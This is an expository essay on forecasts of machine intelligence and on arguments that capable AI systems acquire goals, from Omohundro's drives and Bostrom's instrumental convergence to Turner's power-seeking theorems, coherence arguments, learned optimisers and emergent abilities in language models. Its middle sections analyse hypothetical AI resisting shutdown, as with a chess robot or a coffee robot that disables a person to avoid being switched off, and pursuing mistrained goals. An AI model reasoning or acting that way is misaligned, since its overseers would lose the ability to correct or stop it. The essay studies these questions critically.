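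The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec checked the estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the estimated power of a brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check adds little support because nobody had measured that share.

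Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recorded how his figures had changed. In the 1970s he estimated 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second and thought a project as large as the Apollo programme could reach that in ten years. In the 1980s he compared the retina with the brain by number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>. He then compared them by volume and got 10<sup>14</sup>, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had held throughout that existing computers were fast enough and that the missing ingredient was theory.

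In the early 2000s, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated in a talk, published by Edge as *The Singularity*, that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about twenty years. He added that the software was the more controversial part.

Moravec's forecast for speed was close. The RTX 5090, a graphics card that Nvidia released in 2025 for about $2,000, performs roughly 10<sup>14</sup> arithmetic operations per second at ordinary precision. These operations are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, but they are similar enough to compare. The card has only 32 gigabytes of memory, though, about 3,000 times less than he thought necessary. He had observed that computers tend to have one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, and assumed that this ratio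 would hold. Kurzweil's figure was too high for its date. Even in the less precise four-bit arithmetic used to run some AI models, the card performs about 3.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so $1,000 still buys less than a tenth of what he predicted.

Neither man said that a fast enough computer would develop a mind unaided. Moravec noted that programs for reading print used hand-made rules when computers were slow and learned from examples once computers were faster. He expected large computers to process big training sets "under careful human supervision" and copy the results into many robots, which is close to how companies now train and distribute language models. Experience has supported his claim that faster computers make this kind of learning possible.

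### Buttazzo's date for self-aware machines

Giorgio Buttazzo, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Pavia, made a similar calculation for consciousness. Buttazzo (2001), in *Artificial Consciousness*, suggested that consciousness "seems to represent a step function of brain complexity", absent below the complexity of the human brain and present from there on. He then converted that complexity into computer memory:

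1. A brain has about 10<sup>12</sup> neurons with 10<sup>3</sup> synapses each, or 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.
2. An artificial network stores the strength of a synapse as a number that takes up four bytes, which makes 4 million gigabytes.
3. Other variables, such as the outputs of the neurons, bring the total to 5 million gigabytes.

For the date, he looked at the memory of typical personal computers since 1980 and found that it had grown tenfold every four years:

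$$\text{bytes} = 10^{(\text{year}-1966)/4} \qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad \text{year} = 1966 + 4\log_{10}(\text{bytes})$$

The formula gives 1 megabyte for 1990 and 100 megabytes for 1998. For 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes it gives the year 1966 + 4 × 15.7, or 2029. This is also the year of the war between humans and machines in *Terminator 2*, which Buttazzo discusses in the same article.

The arithmetic is correct, and the date depends little on the assumed number of synapses. Moravec's count of 100 trillion is ten times smaller, and using it would bring the date forward by only four years. The date depends much more on the growth of memory, which slowed. By the formula, a typical personal computer would have a million gigabytes of memory in 2026. Personal computers usually have 16 to 32 gigabytes, which the formula predicted for about 2007 or 2008. Memory has grown tenfold about every 12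 years since 1998, and at that rate personal computers would reach Buttazzo's figure near the end of the century.

Some machines already have that much memory. Buttazzo acknowledged that more powerful computers than personal computers existed, but thought that choosing them would bring the date forward by a few years at most. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer in full operation since 2021, has 158,976 processors with 32 gigabytes each, or about 5.1 million gigabytes. Scientists use it to simulate weather, materials and disease, and nothing it has done suggests that it is conscious.

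This does not refute Buttazzo, because he called the memory "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He also expected progress to depend on theories of neural networks and of the biological mechanisms of mind, for which he could give no dates. But he gave little support for the claim that the memory is necessary. He wrote only that less complex brains appear unable to produce conscious thought, which would rule out consciousness in every animal with a simpler brain than ours. He also held that nobody can measure self-consciousness from outside. If so, nobody could tell whether a machine had become conscious by 2029.

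### Networks that wake up

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, revived Clarke's idea as a serious suggestion in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He listed four ways in which technology might create intelligence greater than human. One was that large computer networks, "and their associated users", might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

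Vinge thought that people and computers working together were an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, since people already have the abilities that are hardest to build. His example was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, whose "group mind" helped administrators keep their computers running. People supplied the intelligence and the goals, and the network let them combine their efforts. Elsewhere he imagined something nearer to Clarke's story, writing that if enough everyday objects contained networked processors, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened".

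In 2008 the writer Kevin Kelly described the world's connected computers as a possible superorganism. He distinguished several claims about it. The first was that it is a manufactured superorganism, and the last was that it is an autonomous, intelligent and conscious one. These distinctions are useful because evidence that the internet regulates its own traffic doesn't show that it feels anything.

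The internet has since grown from millions of users to about six billion, and engineers have put networked processors into cars, watches and light bulbs. Nobody has identified behaviour of the whole network that can be explained only by a single agent, rather than by the people, companies and programs that use it. This counts against an early awakening, but the claim includes no critical number of connections and no agreed sign that an awakening has happened. Vinge's broader forecast remains open until 2030. The AI systems that now surpass people at some intellectual work acquired their abilities through training, not from the connection of computers to one another.

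### Evolving programs with more time and memory

Evolution is a more promising way to get complexity without designing it, because it produced animals and people. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, tried to start evolution inside a computer (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). He wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and released it into a simulated computer called Tierra. Processor time served as energy and memory as space. Random errors altered the copies, and programs that left more descendants became more common. Ray set no target for them to evolve towards. He hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, and argued that evolving machine code "should be able to generate any level of complexity".

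At first the programs became simpler. The University of Delaware Messenger reported that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Some larger programs appeared but soon died out, and the largest had more than 23,000 instructions. Parasites evolved that depended on other programs to reproduce, followed by hosts that were immune to them and "hyper-parasites" that stole processor time. Some hyper-parasites could reproduce only in groups. Ray had not expected so many types.

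An observer could easily describe a hyper-parasite as wanting processor time. This goal-like behaviour arose without a designer, but it came from selection among programs that competed for limited resources and were mostly only a few dozen instructions long.

In Ray's early runs, long programs were at a disadvantage because they took more time to copy. Standish (2002), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, removed it by giving each program processor time in proportion to its length. He also separated length from complexity. If changing an instruction makes no difference to how a program behaves, that instruction carries no information. He therefore counted, in effect, only the instructions that matter:

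$$C = \ell - \log_{32}\omega$$

Here ℓ is the program's length, ω is the number of programs of that length that behave the same way, and 32 is the number of instructions in Tierra's language. A program of 80 instructions with 32<sup>20</sup> equivalents has a complexity of 60.

The longest programs grew from 80 instructions to 526 during a run of 6 billion executed instructions, but complexity did not increase. Russell Standish analysed 26 types that behaved differently from one another, and the handwritten ancestor was the most complex, at about 70. A program of 397 instructions had a complexity of about 34, and the extra length was mostly padding. He warned that the run was not especially long. His later experiment in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* (2006) also found no open-ended growth, and he suggested that researchers should measure whole ecosystems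 instead of single programs. He argued that in the history of life, the growth in complexity is much clearer in the connections between organisms than in the organisms themselves.

Avida, a similar system from Christoph Adami's group, gave a different result when the researchers gave extra processor time to programs that succeeded at arithmetical tasks. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* (2000) reports that a lower bound on the complexity of the fittest program then rose over time. But according to Standish, neither system keeps producing novelty indefinitely, and both appear to exhaust the possibilities of a fairly simple environment. Ray also tried a richer environment by running Tierra across the internet. Programs with several specialised parts survived there, but complexity did not grow as he had hoped.

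*Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) reviews this work and attributes the levelling off to the organisms' environment. In a single niche, complexity rises only until the organisms have absorbed all the information the niche contains. Longer programs, extra memory or more running time alone cannot raise that limit. The paper also presents a model in which predators and prey evolve together, so that each new form changes the environment of the others, and finds that complexity in this model has the potential for open-ended growth.

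### The predictions compared

| Claim | Quantity | Date | Proposed mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems become competent at narrow tasks (Lenat and Feigenbaum) | 50 to 1,000 rules | Already reached by 1987 | Specific knowledge reduces the search for an answer | Supported for narrow tasks |
| Cyc learns by reading (Lenat and Feigenbaum) | Under a million frames | About 1997, with human-level knowledge about 2007 | Knowledge speeds up learning | Failed |
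| Cheap computers match the brain (Moravec) | 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second and 100,000 gigabytes | 2020s | Faster hardware lets programs learn more | Speed roughly reached, memory far short |
| $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computation (Kurzweil) | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second | Early 2020s | Software modelled on the brain | Missed |
| Machines can become self-aware (Buttazzo) | 5 million gigabytes of memory | 2029 | None; memory is only a necessary condition | Memory forecast failing for personal computers; self-awareness **cannot be scored** |
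| Networks wake up (Vinge) | Size and connectedness, with no critical value | 2005 to 2030 | People and computers combine their abilities | **Cannot be scored** |
| Evolving programs reach any level of complexity (Ray) | None stated | None | Competition between programs that copy themselves | New ways of living evolved, but complexity levelled off; with no date, the full claim **cannot be scored** |

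## Arguments that capable systems will have goals, 2007 to 2021

In August 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, published *The Futility of Emergence*, an essay against explaining intelligence by emergence. He pointed out that everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of simpler parts, so calling intelligence emergent rules nothing out. He accepted the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it. Chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, for example, and physicists have a detailed theory of those interactions. But someone who says only that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions about minds.

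This criticism applies to the idea that a large enough network will wake up, but not to von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, because he explained how its parts produce the result. Over the next fourteen years, writers on AI risk mostly argued from optimisation, the search for whatever scores highest by some measure. Their mechanism was that searches for the best way to reach very different goals will often turn up the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. This does not explain how the system came to have a goal.

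### Drives and instrumental goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential version of the argument. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described tendencies that "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" unless designers counteract them. His main example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess well:

- If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess. By its own measure, allowing this is a bad move.
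- Better algorithms would improve all its future games, so it has a reason to improve itself.
- If a modification gave it some other goal, its future versions would stop working on chess. It therefore has a reason to protect its present goal.
- More computers and energy would help it play better, and nothing in its goal tells it to respect their owners.

Omohundro allowed for some exceptions. If the robot's goal is to increase the number in an internal register that counts its wins, it can change the number without playing.

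In the talk that presented the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that is "attempting to accomplish some goal". He therefore included the goal in the definition and did not derive it from the system's power, although the paper's wording, "sufficiently advanced" and "of any design", suggests a complexity threshold. His later summary, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), begins with the condition "If your goal is to play good chess".

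Skill at chess does not by itself give a program these tendencies. Conventional chess programs, from Deep Blue to its much stronger successors, search only through board positions, which include no power switch to protect. To develop these tendencies, Omohundro's robot needs a goal that depends on the outside world and enough knowledge of that world to identify threats to the goal.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) separated the question of which goals a system could have from the question of what it would do to reach them. His answer to the first, the orthogonality thesis, was that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could be extremely good at all of these and use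 them only to count grains of sand. He allowed some constraints. For instance, a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a system that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis counts against the idea that enough intelligence leads to one particular set of aims, whether kind or hostile. It does not settle whether intelligence leads to aims at all, because Bostrom compared agents that already had aims.

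His instrumental convergence thesis concerns instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve other goals. He listed five that would help with a wide range of final goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He preferred not to call them drives, because most people have good reason to file a tax return but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

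Bostrom attached conditions to each of the five instrumental goals. Software that can copy itself may care little about the survival of any one copy. An agent with access to reliable experts may not need more knowledge. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks advanced technology or has equally powerful rivals. Bostrom wrote that agents need "a sufficient level of intelligence" to pursue these goals, but he limited its role to helping an agent find instrumental goals once it has a final goal. The likelihood that an agent notices a useful step rises gradually with its intelligence.

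### Zador, LeCun and Russell on assigned tasks

In September 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Their article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", attributed that wish in humans to natural selection among social animals that competed for survival and status. Machines did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason for them to want power unless people built the wish in.

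Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in an online discussion of the article that an ordinary task is enough. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. Let p be the chance of being switched off, and let the coffee be worth 1. The expected rewards are:

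$$\text{leave the button alone: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{press the button: } 1$$

The best plan is to press the button whenever p is above zero, even if it is one in a million. The robot needs no survival instinct or dislike of people to choose this plan.

LeCun answered that a robot with such a task has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very careless designers would leave out safeguards. If pressing the button carries a penalty c, the robot presses it only when p exceeds c, so a penalty of 0.5 is more than enough when p is 0.01. The disagreement is then about whether designers can foresee every harmful shortcut and penalise it heavily enough, or add new penalties in time for any they miss.

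A task with a clear end may also be less safe than it looks. Bostrom considered an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32, since each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. It would stop only if checking had a drawback or it had something better to do.

In Russell's example, the robot presses the button because someone gave it a task, made the button available and left harm to people out of the reward. Zador and LeCun made a good case that machines will not inherit the instincts of social animals, but the example does not rely on those instincts or on the system's size. The robot does need to predict what the button does, and a more capable system is more likely to predict that correctly.

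### How many goals favour staying switched on

Russell chose the reward in his example, and Alexander Turner and his co-authors asked what would happen with most other rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2021, proves theorems about Markov decision processes. In these mathematical models, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function gives each state a value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

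A toy case shows the idea. An agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose between two others, A and B. Suppose the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six possible orders, and the highest reward is on "off" in two of them. In the other four it is on A or B, and the agent has to stay on to get it. If the rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome has a one-in-three chance of being the best, so staying on is optimal in two cases out of three. With n outcomes available to an agent that stays on and one to an agent that is off, the probability is

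$$P(\text{staying on is optimal}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

This is 10 in 11 when n = 10 and 99 in 100 when n = 99. The formula has no critical value of n, which describes the environment, not the agent's size. If "off" led to more outcomes than "on", most reward functions would favour being off.

Turner and colleagues use symmetry to prove a more general version. Suppose that swapping the labels on some outcomes turns the options one action leaves open into part of the options another leaves open. Then, for most reward functions, the action that keeps the larger set available is optimal. They call this seeking power, where power is roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best result an agent can reach from its present state. In the toy case, if rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average best result is 2/3 for an agent that stays on and 1/2 for one that is off.

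The result depends on how the rewards are chosen. If A and B always have the same reward, staying on is optimal in only half of cases, because the second outcome is never better than the first. Developers also don't draw reward functions at random. If they give "off" the highest reward whenever someone asks for a shutdown, shutting down is optimal, even though staying on would be optimal under most other reward functions.

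The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which training may never find. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents but makes "no claims" about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. Another chapter of the thesis extends the theory to learned policies. Turner later became more cautious about applying the optimal-policy results to trained systems. His 2022 essay "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A system trained this way need not end up with reward as its goal, so the best policy for a reward function may be a poor guide to what training produces.

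Two philosophers have examined the broader claim with decision theory. In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow also imagined agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rational choice favours actions that leave less to chance, keep the agent's desires unchanged or allow more choices later. He found no similar bias towards the other instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the biases he found support predictions of catastrophe only weakly, at best. In "Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?" (2025), Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argued that one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goal. For example, a laboratory gives power to someone who wants to cure a disease, while an army gives power to someone who wants territory. He considered the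 claim more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining almost total power.

### The coherence argument

All these results start with an agent that has a goal or a reward to maximise. The coherence argument is an attempt to get from capability to something like a goal. Omohundro used it in 2007, and Yudkowsky explained it at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). One of Yudkowsky's examples is a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion:

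1. The customer is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays one cent to have pineapple instead.
2. The seller offers onion in place of the pineapple at no charge, and the customer accepts.
3. The seller offers mushroom in place of the onion, again at no charge, and the customer accepts.

The customer now has the original slice and one cent less. If the customer would pay a cent for every swap, each round would cost three cents, and the seller could repeat it until the money ran out. Philosophers call this a money pump. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because onion would need a higher score than pineapple, pineapple than mushroom, and mushroom than onion.

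The customer has followed a dominated strategy, which means that another available strategy was better in some respect and worse in none. Here the better strategy was to keep the first slice. According to the coherence argument, a sufficiently capable agent will avoid dominated strategies, and to do so it must act as if it were maximising expected utility:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here u(x<sub>i</sub>) is the value of outcome x<sub>i</sub> and p<sub>i</sub> is its probability. Suppose an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. A coin toss that gives one orange for heads and three plums for tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so an agent with these values should give up an apple for it. Many writers also supposed that an agent of this kind would pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and would therefore have the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom gave for gaining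 resources and resisting shutdown.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, challenged that further step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Shah showed that any policy at all maximises some utility function, provided the function can depend on the whole history of the world. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

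The agent's actual policy scores 100 over 100 steps and any departure from it scores less, so the policy is optimal even if it consists of twitching on the floor. The pizza customer's choices are also consistent if the customer values that exact sequence of swaps and payments. We can infer nothing about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximises some utility function unless we also know what kind of thing it values. Shah treated the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate argument, and Joseph Carlsmith later made a similar claim an explicit premise of his case for AI risk.

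Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that Shah had ruled out a logical proof but not a tendency. She imagined an assistant program that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week, switches to a $7 one that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership provided. If the program's internal preferences are simply for better memberships and for saving money, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. The program, its makers and its competitors all create some pressure to correct this. Grace thought the correction would usually lead to a more consistent pursuit of the same ordinary things, rather than to a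 preference for strange histories.

She did not claim to know how strong the pressure is. People remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the pressure may not act directly on a system with nothing like preferences. Developers can also create pressure towards consistency through what they reward in training. If they score an agent on how much money it has at the end of a task, paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it started lowers its score, and training will tend to remove the habit. Experiments on language models have since addressed the separate question of whether larger models also become more consistent.

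The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step in a 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*. He argued that none of the theorems that writers on AI had cited shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The best known, by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns both dominated strategies and preferences, but it assumes two of the four axioms.

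One of those two, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is a person who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album and prefers neither. If the person were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, but the dollar may make no difference. In that case, the person has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

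Such a person can avoid a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them worse off, by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Without this policy, someone who has the egg and a dollar could swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar even though neither swap goes against their preferences. With it, once they have given up the egg and the dollar, they refuse the egg alone. Thornley proved that the policy never requires agents to act against their preferences, provided that they know in advance which trades they will be offered and can predict their own later choices. Their strict preferences must also be transitive, so that an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

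Thornley's reply does not affect the pizza example, because the customer's preferences do form a cycle. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends all four axioms, but as requirements of rationality. Thornley answered that money-pump arguments depend on assumptions that an advanced AI might not satisfy, and that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. The inference from "capable" to "has a goal" is therefore weaker than Shah's objection alone would suggest. A capable agent may not maximise any utility function over the outcomes it compares, and an agent that does maximise one over whole histories may not pursue anything we would recognise as a goal.

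### Learned optimisers

Goals could also come from training. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors explored this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that score well on an objective its developers chose. The network it produces may not be one, since a network can score well by following learned rules, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. But training could also produce a network that considers possible plans and picks the best by some internal standard. Hubinger and his co-authors called such a network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser.

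They used a toy model to show when training would favour one. Suppose a task comes in N varieties that each need a different response. Training has a total amount of optimisation P to spend, measured in bits. It can spend all of P on tuning responses in advance, which gives each variety a share of P/N. Or it can spend part of P, written f(x), on building a search procedure that contributes x bits of optimisation whenever the network runs. Each variety then receives

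$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose that P is 1,000 and that building a search procedure worth 20 bits uses 500 of it. With 10 varieties, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, while tuning plus search gives 50 + 20 = 70, so tuning alone is better. With 100 varieties, tuning alone gives 10 bits and the combination gives 5 + 20 = 25. Search becomes worthwhile above 25 varieties, so the threshold depends on how varied the task is, and the formula does not include the number of parameters.

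Other conditions in the paper concern the training process. A process that favours simple solutions may select a short search procedure over a long list of special responses. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, because searching takes many steps. Memory makes search easier to carry out, and a task that involves predicting people may lead a network to learn about planning, since people plan. The network must also be large enough to represent a search procedure before training can find one. Size only makes search possible, though, and a very large network trained on a task that simple rules can solve is unlikely to develop it.

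A learned optimiser's objective can differ from the one its developers used to train it. Suppose that every maze in an agent's training has a green door at its exit. An agent that searches for exits and an agent that searches for green doors will earn the same score, so developers cannot use the score to tell them apart. In a new maze with a green door in the wrong place, the second agent will plan an efficient route to the wrong door. Nobody designed it to look for green doors, but training selected a system that does, and greater ability would only get it to the wrong door faster. Hubinger and his co-authors were reasoning about what training might produce, and researchers have since found evidence of planning inside language models.

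## Sudden abilities in language models, 2020 to 2026

Language models revived the idea of a complexity threshold. As developers built larger models, prediction error, or loss, fell smoothly, in line with scaling laws. But scores on some tasks stayed near zero, or at the level of guessing, across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Researchers first noticed this in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, released in 2020.

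### Jumps in task scores

Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. One example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations to train. In LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jump came at 68 billion parameters and 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

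Another example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when it had seen one worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> training operations, while a 62-billion-parameter version did much worse. This is one of the best cases of a larger model doing what experts thought would need a redesign, although the model still had to learn from a huge amount of text.

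Other results showed that size was not the only factor. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in architecture might explain this. They also considered whether the scoring method could create the jumps. On six of the tasks, small models got better at predicting the correct answer as they grew, even though their scores stayed flat. But Wei and colleagues called scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose between options.

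### How a metric can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explained much more than that. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, and that a task counts as solved only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors are independent, then

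$$\text{probability of solving the task} \approx p^L$$

For an answer of 10 tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 10 right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be correct, a model whose accuracy per token improves from 0.80 to 0.99 goes from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Small tests exaggerate this jump. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token solves about one problem in a thousand, so it will probably score zero on a test with 100 questions.

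Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks, which were not known for sudden abilities. For example, they counted an image as reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff they had chosen.

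Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only when the model rates the correct option as the most likely. This concentration does not show that every reported jump would disappear under a different metric. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore only models whose outputs they had, and they said explicitly that language models might still have emergent abilities.

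A jump caused by strict scoring can still matter in practice, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows steady progress. Such an ability may as well count as emergent for a user who needs correct sums, but it should not in a complexity-threshold argument, because nothing special happens inside the model at the size where the score rises sharply.

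### Thresholds in the loss

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the jumps remain notable because they are hard to predict from smaller models and because developers specify only that the model should predict the next word, not which abilities it should have. Others looked for jumps that would still appear under a different metric.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them throughout training. On eight of 12 sets of questions, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability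 of about 11% (e<sup>−2.2</sup>) for the correct next token. On the exam questions, the turning point remained when the researchers scored the models on the probability they gave the correct answer, which can change gradually.

This threshold is a level of skill at predicting text, which models of different sizes can reach because more training can make up for fewer parameters. In the same study, models of up to 6 billion parameters scored close to chance on these four sets when trained on no more than 500 billion tokens. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text, architecture and method of splitting text into tokens. But *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in small networks trained on a different kind of sequence, where abilities mostly appeared at about the same loss regardless of network size.

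The loss is a less reliable guide across many tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a pattern or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the details of the experiment. A test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one project and a clean one in another with a different setup.

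### The role of chance

Most charts of sudden abilities show one trained model at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small networks on addition, using hundreds of random seeds per size. The training problems used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test problems used 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks doing well and others failing. The share that did well rose gradually with network size.

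This can look like a threshold. Suppose the chance of success is 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% at four increasing network sizes. Someone who trains one network at each size might easily get two failures followed by two successes. A chart of those results would show a sharp jump between the second and third sizes, although the chance of success rose by 15 percentage points at every step.

On this account, the jumps are still more than an effect of scoring. The two clusters remained under a continuous measure of error, so each network had either learned the method or not. The minimum size was also real. Highly successful networks first appeared at three layers, but success became the most common result only in larger networks. A chart with one run per size would therefore put the minimum too high.

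The same paper shows that relevant data can substitute for size. The researchers reset the last layers of Qwen2.5, an open language model, 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. With 0.5 billion parameters and 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero because the model did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, and above 20%, all of them scored about as well as guessing or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached that level at 10%.

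### Induction heads

For a few sudden abilities, researchers know what changes inside the network. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied one that helps models use earlier parts of a text. It depends on attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose that a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" has just appeared again. Treating each word as one token, the mechanism works like this:

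1. A head in one layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" now carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses the new "Mrs" to find the token with that record.
3. The induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs the model never saw in training. It can also make predictions worse. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing "Dursleys" after induction heads formed, but worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter".

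Induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, in-context learning, measured as how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. It then stayed near that value in models of many sizes.

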